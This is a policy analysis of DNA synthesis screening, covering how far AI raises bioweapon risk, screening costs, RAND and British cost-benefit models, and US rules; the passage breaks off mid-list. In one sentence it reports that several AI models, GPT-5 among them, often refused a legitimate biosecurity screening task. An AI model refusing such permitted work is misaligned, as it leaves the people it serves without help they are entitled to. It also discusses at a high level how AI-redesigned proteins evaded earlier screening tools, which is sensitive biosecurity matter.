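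The 1.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of today's risk. Most of the experts expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the survey would then put the risk at 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question later that year, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was still 0.3%. They were a different group, and the event was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the first group assumed a model that scored that well would also be very useful in a laboratory.

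In the table, the experts saw slightly more risk in a high test score than in AI that actually enables half of non-experts to make a live virus, though the real ability ought to be much more alarming. The gap may be noise, and small differences between these medians probably mean little.

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Experts had therefore underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve, but overestimated what beginners would achieve in a laboratory.

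After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median hides wide disagreement, since the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. In this survey, "human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, which neither DNA screening nor chatbot safeguards are designed to prevent.

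### Biological AI models

Trials with chatbots provide little evidence about biological AI models. The clearest sign of what these models can do is that researchers have used Evo 2 to design working viruses. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, so they are no danger to people and may be useful in medicine. But the result shows that a model can now generate complete genomes for a simple virus, and that some of them work. Skilled scientists with a laboratory made and tested the designs, so this is evidence about the most that experts can achieve, not about what beginners can do. Developers of DNA screening software have also had to update their tools because earlier versions could miss some AI-redesigned proteins.

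Using a biological AI model has so far taken specialist knowledge, which limits who can misuse one, but that limit may not last. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which draws on 21 experts, describes general-purpose models as increasingly part of biological research workflows. An agent that can choose, run and interpret a biological model for its user would give untrained people some of an expert's abilities.

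### How much burden this justifies now

One reading of the evidence is that hands-on skill remains the main barrier. About 95% of novices failed the core tasks even with AI, good equipment and all the materials, and specialists still find serious errors in plans made with the newest models. On this reading, AI has added only modestly to the risk from beginners, so costly restrictions on it would take useful help away from many researchers and stop few attacks. The case for DNA screening was made long before chatbots existed, so it does not depend on how much AI adds to the risk.

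The other reading is that null results quickly go out of date. Experts thought AI would need more than five years to match top virologists, but it took a few months. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models it tested were already old. A government that waited for a trial to show a large effect would then need more time to pass a law, while the models kept improving.

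A rough calculation shows how the two readings affect the value of screening. Suppose that without screening all would-be attackers could obtain synthetic DNA, and that 5% of those who obtain it can do the laboratory work. In the middle case of the earlier model, where 80% of suppliers screen, only 44% of would-be attackers obtain it, so screening lowers the overall success rate from 5% to 2.2%.

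If AI makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely, 3.1% of attackers succeed despite screening, compared with 5% when there is neither AI nor screening. AI would have to multiply laboratory success by about 2.3 to cancel the benefit of screening, which is near the top of the range that the trial could not rule out. Screening also becomes more valuable as AI improves. If AI raised laboratory success to 25%, screening would prevent 14 successes per hundred attackers instead of three. This calculation is optimistic because skilled people are probably also better at getting past suppliers, and it ignores people who would not attempt an attack without AI.

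Mandatory screening is therefore worth having on either reading if its burden is as light as supporters expect, and so are the lighter safeguards on AI models. The case for heavier measures, such as blocking most biology questions for everyone or forbidding the open release of advanced models, depends much more on the second reading being right, and direct evidence that AI greatly helps beginners is still limited.

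Governments could decide in advance what would change that. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would put the annual risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%, about double their usual figure. A result like that would be a reasonable trigger for heavier rules, provided governments paid for repeat trials on new models and got the results within weeks.

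## What screening costs DNA suppliers and their customers

Screening costs almost nothing for most orders. Software clears them in about the time a web page takes to load, and the customer never notices. The expense comes from the few orders that a person has to examine, and from keeping reviewers on staff.

Rose, Alexanian and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, describe where the checks come in a purchase. A supplier verifies identity when a customer opens an account and checks the shipping and payment details when an order arrives, but investigates who will use the DNA and why only if the software flags the order. The burden of all this has seven main parts:

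| Part of the burden | Who bears it first |
|---|---|
| Software | The supplier, or the donors behind a free tool |
| Customer checks | The supplier's staff, and customers who fill in forms |
| Expert review of flagged orders | The supplier |
| Delay | The customer |
| Refused orders | The supplier loses a sale and the customer loses the material |
| Record-keeping | The supplier |
| Uncertainty about the rules | Both |

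Customers probably pay most of the cost of screening. If every supplier has to screen, they can all raise their prices a little, which passes the cost to laboratories and then to the investors and public grants that fund them. A supplier that screens voluntarily is less able to raise its prices, because a rival that doesn't screen can undercut it. RAND doesn't assume how the cost is split, and accepts that suppliers may absorb some of it.

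### Why software is cheap and customer checks are not

Suppliers can choose from several free screening tools, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, which comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. SecureDNA's designers give its running costs in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Their prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year on servers costing about $8,000. A very large supplier, with 30 times that volume, would need about $4,000 a year of cloud computing at its own end, or one dollar for every 75 million base pairs.

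These figures leave out the cost of the staff who install the software and deal with its results, and the tools are free only while donors support them. But IFP is right that no supplier can now credibly call sequence screening too expensive. SecureDNA also makes part of the record-keeping cheap by automatically producing a signed and dated certificate that the check took place.

Checking customers' legitimacy costs far more than screening the sequences they order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates for gene-length DNA of £0.10 per order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer checks. For a flagged order, the figures are £0.53 and £73.

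Software can compare a sequence with a database, but no database lists everyone with a good reason to order that sequence. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) write in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* that suppliers should instead collect every new customer's name, address and institution, make sure the email address works and search government watchlists. Many countries have no usable watchlist, and common names produce false matches.

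A flagged order needs stronger proof of identity, evidence that the customer works in the life sciences, and a reason for wanting that particular sequence. Customers asked for a reason often write only "research purposes". A signature from the customer's biosafety officer would help, but these officers can be hard to reach, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The supplier then has to look for evidence in publications, grants or business plans. IBBIS offers free forms for collecting the information, but someone still has to judge it.

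A flagged order can take trained staff several hours to assess, according to *AI to screen DNA orders*, a grant proposal by Acelas. The proposal cites a 2015 estimate that 87% of screening time goes on following up with customers. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (Sharkey, Lekveishvili and colleagues, 2024) summarises public comments on US screening guidance. Many respondents named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost, because it needs expert staff, but most did not consider the guidance an undue burden overall.

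### How far AI reduces the cost

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of this work. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five AI models and two human experts did the same five tasks: confirming the customer's institution, confirming the kind of work the institution does, checking the email address, searching sanctions lists, and finding past work related to the order.

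| Method | Cost per customer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert alone | $14.04 | 15.6 minutes |
| Best AI model, then a human decision | $1.18 | 2.5 minutes |
| AI information-gathering only, average of five models | $0.23 | 1.9 minutes |

The best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to research databases and a sanctions list. Gathering the information cost $0.10, and paying a person to spend just over a minute reading the report and deciding what to do cost another $1.08. The model was right about whether to raise a warning 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans.

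With only 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more, so it doesn't show that the AI and the human experts were equally accurate. The experts were co-authors who knew the field but were not trained screeners, and the researchers put more effort into refining the AI's instructions than into preparing the humans. The lead author decided which answers were correct and could often tell who had written them. Another author works for Aclid, which sells screening software.

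The choice of customers probably matters more. Everyone in the sample had a public record of publications, patents or news coverage. Students, technicians and new start-ups often don't, so both people and AI would find them harder to verify. The profiles also contained truthful information. In a small side test with an invented customer, the models caught most of the warning signs, but 8 of the 10 set-ups accepted a fabricated institution as genuine. The study also did not test whether the final decisions to ship or refuse were right.

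The cost figures exclude setting up the system and everything that happens after the first decision, such as writing to the customer, waiting for documents and checking them. The $14.04 is 15.6 minutes of work at $54 an hour, but a difficult order can take several hours. IFP's claim that AI can cut the cost of customer checks by an order of magnitude therefore holds only for the first step. If a full review costs €100, saving $13 on that step reduces the total by little more than a tenth.

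Newer models may do better, since all the models tested came out before November 2025. The researchers had to exclude several models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. AI safeguards can therefore make DNA screening slightly harder to automate.

### The cost of an average order

To predict how many orders a supplier would flag under new rules, RAND asked people responsible for compliance and legal risk at companies that screen. It arrived at 0.5% to 4%. It assumes that each review costs €100, though some companies cite $20. Multiplying the share of orders flagged by the cost of a review gives the average cost per order:

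| Cost of one review | 0.5% of orders flagged | 4% of orders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | €0.50 | €4.00 |
| $20 | $0.10 | $0.80 |

IFP puts the price of a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, the €100 review adds between 0.2% and 6% to that price, and the $20 review adds at most about 1%. The British figures of £0.95 per order and £73 per flagged order fit this range, since they imply that suppliers flag about 1.3% of orders. For comparison, US airline passengers pay a security fee of around 2% of the average domestic fare.

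Three hours of work at $54 an hour would cost $162, which is more than the €100 that RAND calls conservative. The $20 figure would pay for about 22 minutes at that rate, so it may cover only the routine checks and not the long exchanges that some orders need.

The average also does not show who bears the cost. Most customers will never place a flagged order, while a laboratory that develops vaccines against a dangerous virus may place them every month. A €100 review costs more than the DNA in a $70 order, so a supplier that cares only about profit would make more money by turning such customers away.

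Suppliers now refuse less than 0.001% of orders. RAND expects refusals to increase under any new policy, because suppliers that risk legal trouble for shipping the wrong order will be more cautious. It predicts that they would release 95% to 99% of flagged orders after review and wrongly refuse 0.01% to 0.11% of all the orders they screen, which is at least ten times the present refusal rate. RAND values each lost order at about €1,000 to the EU, mostly in disrupted research. Spread over all orders, this is €0.10 to €1.10 per order, comparable to the cost of the reviews.

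The cost of delay is harder to estimate. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), gene-length DNA arrives in about a week and short pieces can arrive within 24 hours. A two-day review would therefore extend the wait for a gene from about seven days to nine, but could triple the wait for a short piece, from one day to three. Suppliers told RAND that screening shorter sequences would probably produce more flags, particularly on orders for diagnostic tests.

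RAND's estimate of the total burden is much higher than this worked example. It expects an EU mandate to raise the cost of ordering synthetic DNA by about 20% if suppliers pass on all their costs. That figure includes laboratories' paperwork and suppliers' fixed costs as well as reviews. It also covers pieces as short as 50 base pairs, which tend to be cheaper, so any given cost is a larger share of their price. Synthetic DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so research as a whole would cost at most 0.2% more, though the burden could still matter a great deal to a company that sells only DNA.

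### The cost of not knowing the rules

Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Franz and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Suppliers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a supplier would flag or what documents it would then want.

In June 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA for use in diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order and asked for follow-up checks, so NIST sent the same order to several other suppliers and found that their procedures differed. A government agency is easier to verify than most customers, so a small company could expect at least as much trouble.

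Part of the cause is that no government has specified in enough detail which sequences suppliers should flag, so each supplier chooses its own database. As IFP points out, a supplier that flags too much loses legitimate customers, while one that flags too little may face penalties under a future law. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has begun to fill the gap and has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences.

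This is compatible with the complaint that expert review costs the most, since unclear rules produce more borderline orders for experts to review. But the standards for judging customers are less developed, and Carter and colleagues don't think they are settled enough yet for anyone to certify that a supplier meets them. Judging customers is particularly hard for suppliers that serve poorer countries, because an email address that doesn't match the customer's institution can look suspicious, yet legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts. Researchers there may therefore wait longer for DNA.

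IFP notes that a researcher who buys from three companies has to pass three separate checks, so the cost of checking that person may triple.

### Why small suppliers pay more per order

Some screening costs hardly depend on how much a supplier sells. A supplier has to train staff, write procedures, take legal advice and prepare for inspections whether it ships a thousand orders a year or a million. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $50,000 a year and that the average order is worth $140, the midpoint of IFP's range.

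| Supplier | Orders a year | Fixed cost per order | Share of a $140 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 | $25.00 | 18% |
| Large | 500,000 | $0.10 | Less than 0.1% |

A large supplier would need a bigger compliance department, but even if it spent ten times as much, the cost would be only $1 per order. The small supplier could narrow the gap by buying a service that handles all of its screening. If it sold difficult sequences at $1,000 an order, the $25 cost would also be a much smaller burden, at 2.5% of the price.

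A legal requirement also adds costs for suppliers that already screen. RAND's model assigns them higher direct screening costs under a mandate, because managers give more attention to a legal duty than to a voluntary commitment, and bring in lawyers and formal controls. Mandates may therefore burden these firms more than the firms' support for them suggests.

### The disadvantage of screening alone

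A supplier that screens pays for protection that mostly benefits others, as a driver who buys LoJack does. Screening may not spare the supplier much blame either, since IFP points out that misused DNA is hard to trace to its manufacturer without good records. In purely commercial terms, a supplier does best by skipping the checks while everyone else does them.

Even a small screening cost can take a large share of a supplier's profit. If a supplier makes a $10 profit on a $100 order, a $2 screening cost is only 2% of the price but a fifth of the profit. This burden grows as DNA gets cheaper, unless screening costs fall as fast. Respondents to the US guidance had already noticed screening becoming more expensive relative to the DNA.

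The evidence that suppliers lose business by screening is mixed. Some suppliers told RAND that they could not compete with companies that skip screening, as Gammack fears. Others had seen no harm to their business, or had so many customers that they would not have noticed losing a few. Screening also sometimes attracts customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. A supplier's incentive to screen therefore depends heavily on whether its customers have a reason to care about screening.

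### Would a mandate protect the largest companies?

Critics suspect that the industry's support for a legal screening requirement is partly an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Large suppliers already have screening staff, so the requirement would cost them relatively little and could keep smaller competitors out.

Franz and colleagues, who work for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, find this charge "largely unpersuasive". They argue that newcomers struggle in the bulk market, much of which is controlled by about four companies, mainly because large factories make DNA more cheaply. Dozens of smaller suppliers compete instead on long or complex sequences, which are so expensive to make that screening is a small part of the cost. Many start-ups also work closely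 with their customers and routinely learn what the DNA is for, so regulators could accept lighter paperwork from them.

The argument about specialists is convincing, as the $1,000 order above shows. It is much weaker for a start-up that wants to sell cheap, standard DNA, where the same fixed cost is 18% of the price. The four large companies would no doubt go on competing with each other, but that would do little to help a new company enter the market. Franz and colleagues themselves expect screening to be more cost-effective in the United States because larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders, which is the advantage that worries the critics.

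Their evidence comes largely from interviews, and they favour a mandate. They say many in the industry want one, citing conversations with companies and scientists who had already spoken out in favour. Such interviews can't measure how many people the rules would deter from starting a company. Most of the suppliers RAND interviewed also supported a mandate, but expected it to be harder at first for companies with few orders or low margins, and thought some might need help.

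Regulatory capture looks like a real but limited risk, concentrated among small suppliers of low-priced DNA. Its size would depend on the details of the law. Rules that accept free software and simple records would keep fixed costs low, whereas requiring expensive certification could raise them well above $50,000. The details that large suppliers lobby for would be better evidence of their motives than their support for a mandate is.

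If a costly screening mandate drove small suppliers out of the market, there would be fewer places to obtain dangerous DNA, and regulators could supervise the remaining suppliers more easily. Some of the companies driven out might be the ones that screen badly, but their honest customers would have less choice and probably pay higher prices.

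## Whether the benefits of screening exceed its costs

Suppliers and customers pay for screening every year, whether or not anyone tries to misuse synthetic DNA. The benefit comes only if screening prevents a disaster, and in most years there would have been no disaster to prevent. Cost–benefit analysis makes the two comparable by averaging the benefit over many possible years:

expected annual benefit = chance of the disaster each year × share of such disasters that the policy prevents × harm done by one disaster

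Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year and would do €20 trillion of harm. The expected loss is then €200 billion a year. A policy that prevented one in a thousand such pandemics would be worth €200 million a year, even though it would prevent only one every 100,000 years on average. The harm includes deaths and illness, which economists count by putting a price on each year of healthy life lost.

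Nobody can measure the probability or the harm of an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error in either makes the estimated benefit of screening wrong by a factor of ten. Costs are easier to check. A cost-benefit estimate is therefore most useful for showing how wrong the guesses about probability and harm could be before screening stopped being worthwhile.

### The British study and the government's response

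In a study published in December 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that screening would bring £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent. According to Franz and colleagues, the Centre used the standard method for government cost–benefit analysis and assessed a universal mandate covering orders longer than 50 base pairs. The benefits come from fewer pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents. Franz and colleagues expect broadly similar results for the United States, because few of the inputs are specific to Britain.

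The government did not change its policy immediately. In February 2026 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the science department was still monitoring uptake of its 2024 voluntary guidance and had invited the Centre to present its findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). He neither accepted nor disputed the £3.50 figure. The department has also worked with RAND Europe on a survey of how British suppliers and users screen. By August ministers were considering new legislation, including a screening requirement, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

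### How RAND modelled three policies

RAND's study of the European Union, published in March 2026, covers more options. RAND adapted the Centre's model and Richard Bruns co-wrote both studies, so the RAND study is not an independent check on the British result.

RAND compared three policies with current practice:

- **Voluntary guidance.** The EU publishes a code of conduct, with no penalties for ignoring it.
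- **A funding condition.** Researchers with EU grants must buy from suppliers that screen.
- **A universal mandate.** All suppliers must screen and all professional users must buy from suppliers that do, with inspections and penalties. The proposed EU Biotech Act would work this way.

The model has more than 200 inputs, such as staff time, market growth and the chance of a pandemic. Since most are uncertain, RAND gave each a spread of possible values. A computer picked one value for every input, calculated the costs and benefits, and repeated this 1,000 times. The results are the average of those runs and the range that contains the middle 90%. That range reflects uncertainty about the inputs, not variation from year to year. In nearly every year, people would see costs and no visible benefit.

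The model includes outbreaks of several sizes, damage to agriculture, and local attacks or accidents. Pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 account for most of the benefit. RAND attributes about half of the risk to accidents and half to attacks, and divides the attackers into two types. Naive attackers don't know about screening and order from a supplier at random. Strategic attackers look for an EU supplier that ignores the rules, then for a foreign supplier that doesn't screen, and may have other workarounds. Each workaround could ruin the attack by using up resources or producing inferior material, and attackers who run out of options give up.

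These are the ten-year averages, in millions of euros a year, with the 90% range in brackets:

| | Voluntary guidance | Funding condition | Universal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 38 (18 to 72) | 140 (50 to 300) | 660 (150 to 1,710) |
| Benefit | 180 (0 to 770) | 920 (50 to 3,390) | 4,100 (300 to 14,800) |
| Net benefit | 140 (−40 to 720) | 780 (−70 to 3,250) | 3,500 (−400 to 14,000) |
| Attacks stopped | 1% (0% to 3%) | 6% (2% to 11%) | 35% (23% to 49%) |

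RAND's summary gives higher figures, with annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a funding condition and €4.6 billion for a mandate. The report presents these as annual figures for the whole ten years, but they are the results for 2036, the last year it shows and the one with the largest net benefits. The mandate figure is about 30% above the ten-year average of €3.5 billion.

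All three ranges for net benefit extend below zero. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7% of the simulations, mostly those with a low chance of a pandemic.

The rise from 6% to 35% of attacks stopped fits Sentinel Bio's finding that patchy coverage achieves little. A funding condition leaves other suppliers free not to screen, so a strategic attacker can still find one that doesn't. But both models' results follow from the assumption that the attacker keeps trying, so their agreement is weak evidence about how real attackers behave.

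### How little a mandate has to achieve

A benefit of several billion euros a year sounds like a bold claim about what screening can do. Working backwards shows that it is a modest one. RAND puts the benefit of a mandate in 2027 at €2.9 billion and the harm of one large pandemic to the EU at €12–28 trillion. Taking €20 trillion as the harm, and treating all of the benefit as pandemics prevented:

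€2.9 billion ÷ €20 trillion = 0.0145%

The mandate therefore has to lower the yearly chance of a pandemic by about 0.015 percentage points, from 1% to 0.985%, which means preventing about one pandemic every 7,000 years. Just to cover its 2027 cost of €420 million, it would have to prevent one every 48,000 years.

The reduction is small because the mandate would stop 35% of only those attacks that would have used DNA ordered in the EU, and most of the world's risk arises elsewhere or doesn't involve bought DNA. A change of 0.015 points is also far too small to observe, so no later evaluation could confirm that the mandate had worked as predicted, and governments have to judge it by the assumptions behind the prediction.

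RAND calculated how far four of those assumptions could move, one at a time, before the mandate's net benefit in 2036 fell to zero. The mandate would fail if:

- the annual chance of a large pandemic caused by people were below 0.06%, compared with 1% in the model;
- the harm of such a pandemic were below €1 trillion;
- fewer than 20% of those covered complied;
- more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU, compared with an expected 0.6%.

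At least three of these thresholds look too generous. In the 2036 results, the mandate brings benefits of €5.5 billion for costs of €980 million, a ratio of 5.6. Nearly all of the benefit depends on large pandemics, so dividing their probability by 5.6 should eliminate the net benefit. This gives a threshold of about 0.18% for the annual risk, three times the published one. The same arithmetic gives about €3.6 trillion for the harm and roughly 7% for lost research. Anyone can download RAND's spreadsheet, so it should be possible to find out why the figures differ. The stricter thresholds are safer to use until the difference is explained.

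They still leave a wide margin for research losses. The margin on annual risk is much narrower, because some of the experts' forecasts are not far above 0.18%.

### Whether the forecast event matches the harm

The 1% figure is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. RAND describes the survey as finding a 1.5% annual chance, at current levels of AI capability, of an event about as harmful as COVID-19. But the Institute asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and COVID-19's official death toll is over seven million, so the model combines the probability of one event with the harm of a much larger one. The 1.5% estimate was also conditional on AI being as good as top virologists, and without that condition the median was 0.3%.

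How much the mismatch matters depends on how deadly a typical epidemic of this kind would be. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The central estimate is about a third of COVID-19's official death toll. The economic harm might be more than a third of COVID-19's, since governments may close schools and borders for a smaller outbreak too.

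The model leaves out possible pandemics far worse than COVID-19. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, which would be over 80 million people. Generalist forecasters with strong records put the chance by 2050 at 1.5%, and experts in the field at 8%. This works out at roughly 0.06% a year between 2030 and 2050 for the generalists and 0.34% for the experts. Even the lower figure adds a lot to the expected harm, because each such event would cause more than ten times COVID-19's official death toll.

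A probability above 0.3% is also reasonable, because that figure is a median and an expected value requires an average, which a few very worried experts can raise well above the median. In Parry and colleagues' later survey, for instance, a quarter of the answers were 1% or higher. An average near 1% is therefore defensible, even though most forecasters would give a lower number. Much of the disagreement about the value of screening is about how much weight to give the worried minority.

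In Righetti's own estimates, the risk also depends on AI. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% at baseline. It rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, AI also helps with planning, and nobody adds safeguards. Righetti's reviewers estimated 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. The total risk should be higher, because these figures cover only one kind of attacker and leave out laboratory accidents. The estimates are not fully independent of the survey, which Righetti co-wrote.

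### Accidents and foreign suppliers

Preventing accidents accounts for €1.8 billion, or 44%, of the mandate's average benefit. This part of the estimate deserves more doubt than it usually gets. RAND assumes that screening can't prevent accidents in laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, since those laboratories would pass the checks, but that it would prevent almost all accidents elsewhere, which RAND expects to make up about half of the total. These accidents happen when an amateur tries a reckless experiment or when someone orders the wrong sequence.

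Mistaken orders seem unlikely to cause many pandemics. Someone would have to turn the DNA into a live virus before it could escape, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that most beginners fail at such work even when they are trying. Reckless amateurs are a more plausible danger, but few would have the skill. Leaving out accidents reduces the benefit to €2.3 billion a year, which is still 3.5 times the cost.

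The estimate for attacks has a different weakness, which is that it may be too low for the share that still succeed under the mandate. RAND puts this share at 65%, mostly using DNA from foreign suppliers, and has already subtracted these attacks from the benefit. The proportion of attackers able to import DNA is among the ten inputs that affect the benefit most. If it were a tenth higher, the benefit would fall by about 5%. The modelled mandate also penalises researchers who buy from foreign suppliers that don't screen, which should make honest laboratories comply but would do little to deter someone planning mass murder.

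An EU requirement might also lead foreign suppliers to start screening, since companies that sell in many countries often prefer a single procedure. RAND estimates that this would raise the average benefit from €4.1 billion to €6.1 billion a year. It treats this as an illustration rather than a forecast and rightly leaves it out of the main result, because a supplier could instead screen only its EU orders, or move.

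The following table shows how the mandate's average benefit varies with some of these assumptions, if the cost stays at €660 million a year and benefits are proportional to risk and harm.

| Change to the assumptions | Benefit (€ billion a year) | Benefit per €1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| No benefit from preventing accidents | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Harm of each pandemic cut to a third | 1.4 | 2.1 |
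| Annual risk of 0.3% instead of 1% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Both lower risk and lower harm | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The mandate's benefits still exceed its costs under each of these changes alone, but not when risk and harm are both lower. The combined case is too pessimistic as a central estimate, because it uses median figures for both inputs and ignores the worst pandemics. Still, it shows that the result is less secure than the single-input thresholds suggest. A return of about €2 for every €1 is a more cautious basis for policy than €6, and it still supports a mandate.

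Another reason for caution is that an advocate of screening, Sentinel Bio, commissioned the study. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings and that its reports go through peer review. With 200 uncertain inputs, though, an analyst who expects a particular answer can make choices that favour it without doing anything improper. Among the visible choices, matching the forecast to a COVID-sized event and using 2036 for the headline make the mandate look better, while the €100 assumed for each customer review probably makes it look worse.

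### What lost research is worth

A mandate would cost €660 million a year. The largest part is lost research, at €310 million, followed by suppliers' screening costs, at €270 million. RAND expects some researchers to lose legitimate orders to mistaken refusals, some to be put off by the rules, and some to buy less because prices rise. It estimates that researchers being put off, higher prices and research programmes leaving the EU would together reduce orders by 0.6% under a mandate, by 0.1% under a funding condition, and not at all under voluntary guidance.

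The evidence for these percentages is thin. Apart from introductory talks with EU officials, RAND interviewed three suppliers, one university user and one screening expert. It acknowledges that these interviewees don't represent the sector. It also checked the percentages against the small expected rise in research costs.

The average loss per order is €1,000, with a range of €100 to €3,100. It depends on whether researchers then make the DNA themselves, find a supplier that breaks the rules, move the work abroad or abandon it. Abandoning the research is by far the most expensive outcome. RAND uses Clancy's estimate that the value of biological research to humanity is 50 to 300 times its cost, and assigns the EU a share of that value equal to its share of the world economy.

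If DNA is 1% of a research budget, a €100 order supports €10,000 of research. If that research is worth 50 times its cost, it is worth €500,000 to the world and around €80,000 to the EU, which has about a sixth of the world economy. On this rough calculation, an average loss of €1,000 per lost order means that researchers abandon the work after only about one lost order in 80.

That may be right, because most people whose order falls through will try again elsewhere. But if they gave up one time in ten, the average loss would be about €8,000 per order. Research losses would rise to roughly €2.5 billion a year and the mandate's total cost to €2.8 billion. The benefit of €4.1 billion would still exceed the cost, but would be only about 1.4 times as large. A quick appeal for wrongly refused orders might therefore save more than cheaper software would.

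RAND doesn't fully count the longer-term effects on innovation, such as new fields developing outside the EU. It does count the damage to research that screening would prevent, since a pandemic traced to synthetic DNA could provoke a backlash that cuts biotechnology funding and discourages people from entering the field.

### Ratio or net benefit

In the 2036 results, each €1 of cost yields about €7 of benefit under a funding condition and about €6 under a mandate. A government that chose the policy with the best ratio would therefore stop at the funding condition.

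The condition has a slightly better benefit-cost ratio because it costs less per order covered. RAND estimates the indirect costs of a legal duty at one to three times the direct cost of compliance. The mandate also discourages more research than the condition does. As a result, the mandate costs suppliers about seven times as much as the condition, while its total benefit is only four and a half times as large.

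The difference between the two ratios is too small to matter much. Averaged over ten years, the ratio is 6.6 for the condition and 6.2 for the mandate, and in 2027 the mandate's is slightly higher. Also, 60% of the condition's benefit comes from preventing accidents, which is the more doubtful part of the estimate. If only attacks are counted, the mandate does better, with a return of 3.5 to 1 against 2.6 to 1 for the condition.

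Even a large difference between the ratios would not settle the choice. A ratio is the right guide when someone has a fixed budget to divide among projects and can expand the best ones. A government can't expand a funding condition beyond the researchers it funds, so the decision turns on whether each step towards a stricter policy is worth its extra cost. The ten-year averages, in millions of euros a year, give this comparison:

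| Step | Extra cost | Extra benefit | Benefit per extra €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From current practice to voluntary guidance | 38 | 180 | 4.7 |
| From voluntary guidance to a funding condition | 102 | 740 | 7.3 |
| From a funding condition to a mandate | 520 | 3,180 | 6.1 |

Stopping at the funding condition would save €520 million a year but give up €3.2 billion of benefit. The choice between the three policies should therefore be based on net benefit, which is clearly highest under the mandate.

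The ratio is still useful as a margin for error, since a ratio of 6 means that the benefits could fall to a sixth of the estimate before the costs exceeded them. It is less useful for comparing screening with different kinds of work. UKHSA, the British public health agency, estimates that it produces £7.20 of benefit for every £1 of its funding, but that is the average return on everything it already does, not the return on its next pound.

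The comparison also depends on whose costs are counted. EU and national authorities would spend about €18 million a year on a mandate, or 3% of its total cost, compared with €16 million on a funding condition. A finance ministry that looked only at public spending would find the mandate a bargain, because suppliers and researchers would bear almost all of the additional cost.

Doubts about the size of the risk don't strengthen the case for a funding condition much, because the two policies have such similar ratios of benefits to costs that they would start to lose money at about the same point. In the pessimistic case, where both risk and harm are lower, the condition's costs would exceed its benefits by about €50 million a year, compared with €250 million for the mandate. Halving the mandate's costs would turn the mandate's loss into a small gain.

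## How the rules can be written to keep the burden low

Two laws that aim to stop the same orders can impose very different costs, depending on who must comply and how much the laws leave suppliers to work out. The United States has tried voluntary guidance and funding conditions, and bills now before Congress would create a universal mandate.

The traditional case for voluntary standards is that biotechnology changes faster than law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argues that regulations are slow to write and hard to change, and prefers industry guidelines that governments reinforce with policies that reward responsible behaviour. Guidance also costs little. The US health department's guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern and record the transfer. Britain's 2024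 guidance likewise covers both suppliers and users. But IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage.

### The US policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. As a condition of federal life-science funding, anyone who receives it, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, and the whole policy is in force from October 2027.

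NTI lists what a supplier has to do to qualify:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more (a nucleotide is one unit of a DNA or RNA chain) with software that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
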